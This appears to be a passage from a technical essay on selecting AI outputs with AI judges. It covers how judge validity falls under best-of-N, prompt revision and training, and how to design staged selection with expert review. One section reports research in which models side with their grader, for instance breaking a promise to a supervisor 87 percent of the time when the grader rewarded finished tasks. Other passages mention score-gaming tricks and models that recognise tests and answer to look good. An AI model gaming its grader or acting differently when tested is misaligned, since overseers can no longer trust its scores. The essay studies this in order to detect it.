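| Share kept | Judge-pleasing outputs among those kept | Average quality | Average quality if no output had the boost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.46 | 0.48 |
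| 10% | 35% | 0.86 | 1.05 |
| 1% | 85% | 1.05 | 1.60 |

Validity in the whole pool falls only from .60 to .55, a change that a sample of a few hundred labels could easily miss. Yet the developer who keeps the top 1 percent loses a third of the gain from selection. (The loss then stops growing. At the top 0.1 percent nearly all the survivors have the boost, so the judge is mostly ranking them against one another.)

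In *Evaluating the Impact of Faking on the Criterion‐Related Validity of Personality Assessments*, Speer, Delacruz and colleagues compared 80 matched pairs of personality test samples. In each pair, one group answered honestly and the other had a reason to fake. Validity in the groups with a reason to fake was 64 to 72 percent of validity in the honest groups, depending on the trait. In 55 of the pairs, researchers had told people to fake or to respond as if they wanted the job, but validity also fell in the 25 pairs that used real applicants.

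Loy, Christiansen and colleagues, in *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low‐Stakes and High‐Stakes Employment Settings*, found that in matched studies, validity fell from .27 when little depended on the result to .12 when a job did. In unmatched studies, it fell from .17 to .13. The matched comparison is better in principle, since unmatched studies can differ in the test, the job and much else, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

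Range restriction could probably explain only a little of the drop. To lower validity from .27 to .12 on its own, it would require a u of about .43, which means hiring the top 13 percent on that one test. At the published average u for personality tests, about .90, validity would fall only to .24.

Some researchers think that faking barely affects validity, or even raises it. Buehl, Melchers and colleagues (2018) describe the argument that faking well in an interview takes abilities that may also help on the job. *How to defend personality measurement*, by Hogan Assessments, which publishes personality tests, cites a study in which 95 percent of real applicants got the same scores on a second attempt, while 2.5 percent scored higher and 2.5 percent scored lower. But these people were applying for jobs both times, so one would expect stable scores if they had presented themselves equally favourably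 on each attempt.

A test can remain useful despite faking. Speer and colleagues conclude that personality tests generally did, and the average differences they found were only .05 to .08 in absolute terms. But as the table shows, a small change in the overall correlation can accompany a large change at the top.

Applicants also have to guess what will score well, while a model is trained on the scores of thousands of its own outputs. There is therefore no reason to expect an AI evaluator's loss of validity to stop at about a third.

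### Weights, selection and prompts

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares three ways of using an evaluator's scores: changing the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), selecting among its outputs, and revising its prompt. It includes an example small enough to calculate exactly, with two evaluators that have different faults and a model that can produce only five outputs.

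| Output | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the model's outputs | 50% | 30% | 16% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| True quality | 0 | .50 | .90 | .40 | .10 |
| Score from the first evaluator | 0 | .45 | .80 | .92 | 1.00 |
| Score from the second evaluator | .90 | .50 | .85 | .40 | .10 |

The first evaluator overrates two rare outputs, d and e. The second overrates output a, which is worthless and makes up half of what the model writes. Average quality before optimization is .31.

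Under the first evaluator, best-of-N raises quality to at most .68, then lowers it towards .10 as e wins more often. Wahi represents training by a formula that can shift probability freely among the five outputs. With this formula, quality peaks at .67 and falls to .40 at the strongest setting. Wahi represents a revised prompt by a shift of limited size in one fixed direction. The limit keeps the model from always producing e, and quality ends at .60.

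The limit does not protect quality under the second evaluator. The prompt method ends with an average score of .87 and a quality of .04, because the overrated output was already common and a modest shift is enough to reach it. Best-of-N and training also lower quality from the start. Wahi concludes that none of the three methods is always the safest. A method's safety depends on which of the evaluator's mistakes it can reach.

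The example also shows how badly an earlier validity figure can mislead. In the original pool, the first evaluator's validity is .93. After the prompt revision, d rises from 3.5 to 28 percent of outputs and e from 0.5 to 11 percent, and validity falls to approximately zero. The standard deviation of the scores falls to .61 of its old value, from which the range restriction formula would predict a validity of .84.

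Validity is also about zero among the winners of best-of-8 from the unchanged model, so this problem isn't unique to prompting. All three methods in this example only change how common the same five outputs are, and no two outputs share a score. The example therefore can't include the worse possibility from the start of this section, where outputs with the same score become worse.

Wahi gives a limit on the damage. If the evaluator's errors on all possible outputs lie within a range of width M, optimization can increase the average overstatement of quality by at most M√(d/2), where d is the KL divergence between the new outputs and the old. With M = 1, a divergence of .02 limits the increase to .10. At a divergence of 2 the limit is 1, the full range of the errors, so it rules out nothing. Developers can control this divergence by penalising it during training, and often do. Capping the number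 of edits to a prompt doesn't control it, because a single new line can change a model's behaviour a great deal.

Developers also combine the methods. Suppose one output in 1,000 contains a trick that earns the top score. Best-of-16 would return it 1.6 percent of the time, which may be tolerable. If a revised prompt makes the trick appear in one output in 50, best-of-16 returns it 28 percent of the time. An audit of best-of-16 under the old prompt does not measure this risk. If the developer then trains the model on the winners, the trick becomes part of the model's ordinary behaviour.

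### Why training changes more than the score rewards

Training can spread habits that nobody rewarded. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that such habits follow the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that can be read off the output, the equation is

change in the trait's average level = covariance of w and the trait

where w is how many times as likely a training step makes each output. If 20 percent of outputs flatter the user, and a step makes those outputs 1.5 times as likely and all others .875 times as likely, the covariance is .10 and flattery rises to 30 percent. It makes no difference whether the flattery earned the reward or just tended to accompany something that did.

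Soubki and colleagues tested this on a small Qwen model answering arithmetic questions with four options. Each training question came with a hint attributed to another person, and the model earned a reward only for the right answer. They then gave the trained models questions with wrong hints. Models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint.

That experiment rewarded the model for actually being correct, so even a flawless evaluator can change the mix of outputs a developer gets. Following a hint that is right half the time beats guessing among four options, and the training questions did too little to make the model learn arithmetic instead. If a developer then used a judge to score the model's answers, mistakes from following wrong hints would be much more common than when they last checked the judge.

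### Models that side with their grader

Pursuing the evaluator's approval is the habit that most directly affects validity. Researchers call a model that does this a reward-seeker, and the evaluator that scores its outputs a grader. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeker behaves the same way as a model that simply does the task.

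In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by giving models false beliefs. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and style guides, stating that the grader preferred one way of writing a piece of code and the developer's leadership preferred another. They taught a second copy the reverse, then gave both copies coding tasks. If each copy tends to write code the way it learned the grader prefers, the difference between their code measures how far the model sides with the grader. To check the method, the researchers applied it to three models they had trained to please a known party. It identified the right party each time on short programming tasks.

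They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one capabilities training run with no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users or the developer. Little changed in comparisons that didn't involve the grader, such as users against the developer.

Another test made models choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87 percent of the time after learning that the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 9 percent of the time after learning that the grader rewarded honesty. An earlier version broke it 40 and 24 percent of the time, respectively. Deliberately training gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

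The difference between 87 and 9 percent is what matters most to anyone using an evaluator. The same model looks honest or dishonest depending on what it has learned about its grader, so good scores on an honesty test may be weak evidence of how it behaves when it believes that something else earns the reward or that nobody is scoring it.

Training could plausibly favour this because working out what the grader rewards can help on every kind of task, whereas a trick specific to one kind earns a reward only when that kind comes up. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of training, more varied tasks favour strategies that work across many of them, including reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar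 hypothesis from a separate toy model, in which reward-seeking can win out even if it starts out very rare, provided the tasks are varied enough.

If that is right, the usual remedy of training on a wider range of tasks could make this problem worse, but the evidence so far is limited. Højmark and colleagues studied versions of o3 without safety training, mainly on code, and acknowledge that unnoticed differences between the sets of documents could have affected the results. A replication by vigji (2026), *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, did not find the effect in Olmo 3, an open model available in versions from before and after similar training. Such training evidently doesn't always produce reward-seeking, so developers need to test their own models for it.

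### Signs that the pool has changed

The clearest warning is a score that rises while an independent measure of quality stays flat. Wahi reports that revising a prompt in a working system raised the share of explanations that passed an AI judge from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. The new prompt had adopted vocabulary that the judge tended to score highly.

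The independent measure has to differ from the original evaluation in whatever the system may have exploited. New questions scored by the same judge will expose a system that memorised the old questions, but not one that learned the judge's preferences. A second judge may share those preferences, so the safest measure is again the true standard, applied to fresh outputs.

The second sign is that the judge's validity on fresh outputs is lower than the formula predicts. Suppose the judge had a validity of .60 on the old model's answers, and its scores for the new model's answers have .80 of the old standard deviation. If the relation between score and quality were unchanged, its validity would now be .51. If the developer measures .30 on 200 labelled answers, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from .17 to .42. That excludes .51, so something other than range restriction must have lowered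 the validity. With only 50 labels, the interval would run from .02 to .53, and the developer couldn't tell whether range restriction alone explained the drop.

A more direct test is for the developer to pair an old answer with a new one that has the same score and ask experts to rate the quality of both. In the worked example, answers with the same score differ in quality by a standard deviation of .80, so 100 pairs would reveal an average decline of about a quarter of a standard deviation. This test can detect problems that a correlation misses, since a fault that inflates every new answer's score equally doesn't change the correlation among those answers. It fails only where the new scores are higher than any the old model received.

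Wahi also describes planting a few impossible cases, whose official answers are deliberately wrong. A system that does the task should not give those answers, so a match is a reason to check for leaked labels or another fault in the evaluation. A match does not prove cheating, because it can also come from coincidence or a bug. These cases should not count toward the main score.

Searching a model's written reasoning for mentions of its grader is useful but misses some cases. On tests designed to elicit reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found such reasoning in 30 to 32 percent of the o3 records, but final actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent. Telling a model what its grader prefers and watching how it responds is also unreliable, since some models recognised the question as a test and chose the answer they thought would look good.

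### When to measure validity again

Using a larger N with the same model, prompts and evaluator doesn't require new labels if N stays within the audited range. New labels are needed after any training or prompt revision that used the evaluator's scores, and after training on outputs the evaluator selected, even if nobody thinks of that as optimizing the score. Loy and colleagues advise employers to treat validity from low-stakes testing as provisional until they have figures from real applicants. Similarly, validity measured before a model is trained is provisional until experts have labelled outputs from the trained model.

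A developer who trains continuously can't relabel after every step, but can monitor the average and standard deviation of the evaluator's scores without new labels. A sudden change in either is a good reason to collect labels early. Stable figures are a weaker reason to wait, because a model can replace good answers with overrated ones that get the same scores. It is therefore worth also labelling a sample on a fixed schedule, and always before a release or before using the evaluator to choose data for the next round of training. The sample should be drawn from all the new model's outputs for the prompts in use, since labelling only the outputs the evaluator selected would bring back range restriction.

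## Choose the selection ratio and design the stages

A developer who wants one answer from the pool of 1,000 could let the judge with validity .60 pick it. If the normal model holds even for the highest scores, the top score of 1,000 is expected to be 3.24 standard deviations above average, so the chosen answer has an expected quality of .60 × 3.24, or 1.94. The best answer in the pool would have a quality of about 3.24. More evaluators can narrow that gap, but a second judge costs money and experts cost much more, so the developer has to decide which evaluator sees which answers.

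### Selection in stages

Employers face the same decision and often use multiple hurdles, where everyone takes a cheap test and only those who pass go on to an interview. They can instead give every applicant every test and add up the scores. *Problems and Techniques* (Thorndike, 1947), a volume on the wartime air crew tests, covers both combined scores and separate cutoffs on each test.

Combining evaluators usually raises validity. Sackett and colleagues took five hiring methods and calculated the validity of every possible combination of them, from one method to all five. The average was .47, which is higher than the .42 of the best single method. For two evaluators with the same validity R, whose scores correlate a, the average of their scores has a validity of

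R√(2 / (1 + a))

If two judges each have a validity of .60 and their scores are related only through true quality, the scores correlate at .60 × .60, or .36, and their average has a validity of .73. If the scores correlate at .90, the average has a validity of only .62.

The same difference appears when the judges work in sequence. Suppose the first judge keeps its top 10 percent, among which its own validity is .29. The formula for selection on another variable gives the second judge's validity among those answers, with k = .83 for a 10 percent cut. If the judges are related only through true quality, it is

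(.60 − .36 × .60 × .83) / √((1 − .36² × .83)(1 − .60² × .83)) = .421 / .791 = .53

If their scores correlate .90, it is

(.60 − .90 × .60 × .83) / √((1 − .90² × .83)(1 − .60² × .83)) = .151 / .479 = .32

Some answers are in the top 10 percent because of the first judge's mistakes. A second judge that nearly duplicates the first repeats most of those mistakes, so it orders the surviving answers almost as poorly as the first judge does.

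The next table gives the expected quality of the single answer chosen, for three correlations between the judges' scores.

| How the developer picks one answer | Correlation .36 | Correlation .70 | Correlation .90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge alone | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.94 |
| First judge keeps 100, second judge picks one | 2.19 | 1.97 | 1.94 |
| First judge keeps 100, the average of both picks one | 2.36 | 2.11 | 2.00 |
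| The average of both picks one from all 1,000 | 2.36 | 2.11 | 2.00 |

Ignoring the first judge's scores after the first cut wastes information, even though those scores are poor at ordering the survivors. Averaging both judges' scores for the 100 survivors does practically as well as averaging them for all 1,000, and the second judge does a tenth of the work. (The average should use each judge's standard deviation in the whole pool. Rescaling the scores among the survivors gives the first judge too much weight, because its scores are the ones that the cut has narrowed most.)

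This works only if the first cut is lenient. When the judges' errors are unrelated, a first judge that keeps 100 answers discards the one with the best combined score about 1 percent of the time. If it keeps only 10, it discards that answer about 30 percent of the time.

The expert labels that established two judges' validity are enough to check whether the judges share errors. Two judges with a validity of .60 should correlate .36 with each other if their errors are independent, and any correlation above that comes from shared error. If the judges correlate .70, their errors correlate about .53.

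A low correlation across the pool doesn't rule out a shared mistake at the top. If both judges give their highest score to a trick that appears in one answer in 100, the trick barely affects the correlation between them but decides which answer wins. A developer can check for this by collecting bad answers that the first judge scored very highly and having the second judge score them.

### What experts add as the last stage

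Experts make good final evaluators because they are unlikely to share many of an AI judge's mistakes. Suppose the two judges' scores correlate .70, the ten answers with the highest average scores become finalists, and an expert reads all ten. As in the earlier example, assume that experts' ratings have a reliability of .60 in the whole pool and that their errors are random. Choosing the answer the expert rates highest gives an expected quality of about 2.6, compared with 2.1 without the expert.

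Most of that improvement remains without the second judge. If the first judge picks the ten finalists alone, the expert's choice still averages about 2.5. A developer who can afford a second AI judge of the same family or an hour of a specialist's time, but not both, should choose the specialist.

With twenty expert readings available, it is better to have two experts read each of ten finalists than to have one expert read each of twenty. The expected quality is about 2.7 with ten finalists and 2.6 with twenty. The extra finalists are worse on average, and a single rating is too noisy to identify the exceptions reliably.

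### How many ratings it takes to check a judge

A developer also needs ratings to establish the judge's validity in the first place, and here the best way to spend them is different. The number needed to distinguish a correlation r from zero is approximately

n = 3 + (2.80 / z)², where z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

The constant 2.80 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the correlation at the conventional 5 percent significance level. The required sample size, n, is about 20 for a validity of .60 in the whole pool, about 91 for a validity of .29 among the top 10 percent, and about 150 for a validity of .23 among the top 1 percent. Distinguishing a validity of .29 from one of .20 would take a sample of about 850.

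These figures assume perfectly accurate ratings. With the expert reliability of .60 assumed above, the .29 appears as .21, and detecting it takes about 175 answers with one rating each. Collecting two ratings per answer reduces the number of answers to about 130 but raises the number of ratings to 260. Spreading ratings over many answers is therefore more efficient for measuring validity, but concentrating them on a few is better for choosing a winner.

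A random sample gives an imprecise estimate of the correlation among top-scoring answers. Of 200 randomly chosen answers, only about 20 would come from the top 10 percent by score, and a correlation of .29 among 20 answers has a confidence interval from −.18 to .65. If the developer instead rates 100 answers from the top 10 percent and 100 from the rest, the interval for the top 10 percent narrows to between .10 and .46.

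The developer can also use this sample to estimate validity in the whole pool by weighting each group by its share of the pool, so that each lower-scoring answer counts nine times as much as a top one. The uneven weights reduce precision, so the 200 ratings give roughly as precise an estimate as 120 ratings of randomly chosen answers. The interval around .60 would run from about .47 to .70.

It is safer to plan with the lower end of that interval. Validity also varies between settings. Sackett and colleagues estimate that the validity of structured interviews averages .42 but falls below .18 in about one setting in ten. With a validity of .47, best-of-1,000 would yield an expected quality of 1.5 instead of 1.94.

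### Where on the scale a test measures well

Selection also demands more of some parts of a test than others. Questions that separate poor answers from average ones are useless for choosing among finalists. Item response theory, the standard method for designing large examinations, estimates where on the scale each question is informative. In its common two-parameter form, the probability that a test-taker with ability θ answers a question correctly is

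P = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(θ − d)))

Here d is the question's difficulty and s is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the probability of a correct answer rises with ability near d. The question's information at ability θ is s²P(1 − P), which is greatest when the test-taker has an even chance of answering correctly. Information adds up over questions, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total.

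A question with a discrimination of 1.5 has an information value of .56 for a model whose ability matches its difficulty, and .024 for a model 3 units stronger, which gets it right 99 percent of the time. Reaching a standard error of .3 would take about 20 well-matched questions, or about 450 that are 3 units too easy.

*Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, 2026) applied this model to 29 language models' answers to 428 text-only multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions. The questions were most informative at an ability of −.35, close to the ability of most of the models. Precision fell sharply above zero, which only the two or three strongest models reached. Engineering questions had 69 percent of their information in that upper range but made up only 4 percent of the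 set. For mathematics the figure was about 42 percent.

The location of the peak is uncertain because 29 models are few for estimating two parameters per question, and the estimates shifted when the researchers restarted the calculation. The analysis also left out 85 questions that no model answered correctly, since they could not help compare these models. Some of those questions may separate stronger models, so the full set could distinguish top models better than the analysis suggests.

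*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) applied the same theory to judges. It estimated the underlying quality of each output from the ratings a judge gave under four slightly different wordings of its instructions. The study required a reliability of at least .70 and little change between wordings. None of the seven judges met both standards on every criterion.

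A finer scale made some judges more reliable. GPT-4o's reliability in rating the naturalness of dialogue was .57 on a three-point scale and .95 on a five-point scale. Seven points brought no consistent further improvement. High reliability again did not guarantee validity. Judges of images reached reliabilities of .80 to .96, but their ratings barely correlated with people's. On one image task, the quality implied by some judges' ratings stopped rising, or fell, as human scores rose.

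Choi and colleagues' reliability figure is an average over all outputs, so a judge can pass and still measure the best outputs poorly. If the judge in the worked example gave full marks to every answer that would otherwise score more than one standard deviation above average, about 160 of the 1,000 answers would tie. A random pick among them would have an expected quality of .92, less than half of the 1.94 expected with an unlimited scale. The developer can fix this by adding criteria that only excellent answers meet, or by having the judge compare the finalists directly.

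### Harder questions and adaptive tests

Benchmark makers have responded to stronger models by removing easy questions. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, started with CritPt v2, a set of 70 research-level physics problems, and dropped the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. On the remaining 40, GPT-6 Astra scored 72 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61 percent.

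Removing those problems makes the gap look larger without making the comparison more precise. If both models would always solve the 30 easy problems, their scores on all 70 would be 84 and 78 percent. The gap would be 6 points instead of 11, but both gaps equal about 4.4 problems out of the same 40. Removing the 30 saves the cost of running them, and the developer can spend that money on new hard problems or more attempts.

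Stricter scoring can create a similar impression. In *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), the top five models answered 96 to 98 percent of simple questions correctly on a single attempt. When they had to be correct consistently across repeated attempts and variants of a question, they scored 80.5 to 92.4 percent. Much of that wider range comes from arithmetic, because a model with 98 percent accuracy would get four independent answers all right 92 percent of the time, and one with 96 percent accuracy would do so 85 percent of the time. Repeated attempts do provide more data, and the stricter score is the right one for a product that must not fail.

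HLE-Diamond is a refined 1,000-question version of Humanity's Last Exam from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, with equal numbers of reasoning and knowledge questions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68 percent and GPT-6 Astra scored 64. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, each model answers each question once, so the 4-point difference has a margin of error of about 4 points. Both models scored 78 percent on reasoning, so the whole difference came from the knowledge questions, where Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 percent and GPT-6 Astra scored 50. The overall ranking therefore wouldn't help a developer choose between them for reasoning work.

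Very hard questions are also harder to write correctly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports an update that addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics. Wrong answer keys lower the scores of the strongest models most. If 5 percent of the keys are wrong, a model that solves every problem loses 5 points, while a model that could not have solved those problems anyway loses nothing.

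An adaptive test gives different models different questions. It gives the question that is most informative at the current estimate of the model's ability, updates the estimate from the answer and repeats the process, as described in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026). *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested 38 language models on medical knowledge in this way and stopped when the standard error reached 0.3. The adaptive test cut the time per model from hours to minutes and preserved the models' ranking on the full set of questions.

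A better stopping rule for selection is to continue until the test has separated the candidates. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) does this for tests with continuous scores. Its method gives more questions to close competitors and fewer to models that clearly differ, and when testing either of two models would help, it favours the cheaper one. The method used 32 percent fewer questions than an adaptive test of fixed length and cost 39 percent less.

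Adaptive testing cannot make up for a shortage of suitable questions. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), the questions most informative about a typical model had difficulties close to that model's ability, and the paper's method had little advantage on a benchmark where information was spread evenly. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) estimated that many questions give almost no information about very weak or very strong models. It also compared two ways of ranking questions by information, one of which allows for uncertainty in the estimates. The two rankings correlated +.28 for fairly weak models and −.40 for fairly strong ones, so the choice of method can change which questions a strong model gets.

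### Three ways to limit selection

Better measurement at the top doesn't protect a developer from a fault that no check has found. The usual precaution is to cap N, ideally at the peak found by auditing the top-ranked outputs. Another, which AI safety researchers call quantilization, is to pick at random from a top band, such as the highest-scoring 10 percent.

The table compares these rules for the judge with validity .60. The middle column gives the results if the judge has no special fault, and the last column gives them if one output in 100 contains the score-raising trick described earlier.

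| Rule | Expected quality without the trick | Chance of picking the trick |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,000 | 1.94 | almost 100% |
| Best of 10 | 0.92 | 10% |
| Random pick from the top 10% of 1,000 | 1.05 | 10% |

Both precautions give up about half of the gain, but they limit how common bad outputs can become, however the judge goes wrong. Best-of-N can make any kind of bad output at most N times as common as it is in the pool, and a random pick from the top 10 percent can make it at most ten times as common. The random pick does slightly better for the same risk, but only because it draws on a much larger pool, so capping N makes more sense when generating outputs is expensive.

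Pessimistic scoring lowers the scores of outputs that look unfamiliar. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal representation of typical answers. An answer with a large prediction error is probably unlike those the network was trained on, so the method subtracts a multiple of that error from the reward model's score.

They tested this with answers from a small Llama model and N up to 512. The table gives the percentage of chosen answers that were correct, at the best N and at N = 512.

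| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty beat even a perfectly chosen cap, which would have yielded 79.3 percent. Accuracy still declined at large N in every case, so an audit is still needed.

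On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar-looking answer worked best. Yu and colleagues had trained the penalty only on GSM8K, and they attribute this result to the reward model's unreliability on harder problems. Part of the benefit may come from format. In one of their examples, the answer that the reward model scored highest was wrong and broke the formatting instructions, while the answer that the penalty favoured was correct and followed them.

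Pessimistic scoring penalises answers that are unusual because they are exceptionally good. That matters little in school mathematics, where correct solutions tend to look alike, but a developer looking for an original research proposal would be penalising originality. Yu and colleagues similarly consider an earlier method too conservative because it keeps the selected answers, as a set, close to what the model usually writes.

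### The full design for one answer in 1,000

The following design uses the judge with validity .60 and reliability .85, a second judge with the same validity whose scores correlate .70 with the first judge's, and experts whose ratings have reliability .60.

1. Before relying on either judge, collect pools of answers to similar questions from the current model. Have experts rate 100 answers from the first judge's top 10 percent and 100 from the rest, and calculate both judges' validity in the whole pool and at the top.
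2. Audit how quality changes with rank, in pools as large as the one planned. If quality falls near the top, cap N or use one of the other limits.
3. Generate the 1,000 answers and have the first judge score them all. Keep the top 100.
4. Have the second judge score those 100, and average the two judges' scores.
5. Send ten finalists to the experts. Take five with the highest average scores and five at random from the other 95.
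6. Have two experts read all ten without seeing the scores, and choose the answer with the highest average rating.
7. Have an expert who took no part in the choice rate the winner alongside a random answer from the original pool, without knowing which is which.

The five random finalists protect against a trick that fools both judges. If ten of the 1,000 answers contain such a trick, they would fill every place in a final based on scores alone, and the experts would have nothing good to choose. With five random finalists, the experts' choice would still have an expected quality of about 1.8. If there is no trick, including the random finalists lowers expected quality only from about 2.7 to about 2.6.

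Step 7 is necessary because the winner's curse also affects the experts' ratings. With these figures, the two ratings used to choose the winner will overstate its quality by about half a standard deviation on average. A single new rating is too noisy to correct this for one answer, but repeating the design for 50 questions would measure the winners' average advantage to within about half a standard deviation.

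If each answer is worth less than an hour of expert time, the developer can stop after step 4 and take the answer with the highest average score, which has an expected quality of 2.1. Steps 1 and 2 are still worth doing, because the developer does them only once, not for every question.

### What to report

Anyone who publishes a result obtained by selection should give readers enough information to judge how much selection affected it. The right-hand column gives the figures the design above should produce if its assumptions hold.

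| Figure to report | In the worked design |
|---|---|
| The pool, and any earlier filtering | 1,000 unfiltered answers from one model to one question |
| The selection ratio at each stage | 100 of 1,000, then 10 of 100 (half of them at random), then 1 of 10 |
| Each judge's validity in the pool, with its interval | .60 (.47 to .70 for the first judge) |
| The first judge's validity among its top 10 percent | .29 (.10 to .46) |
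| The correlation between the two judges | .70 |
| The largest pool in which anyone audited the top ranks | 1,000 |
| The winner's quality according to fresh raters | 2.6 standard deviations above a random answer, give or take about half, over 50 questions |
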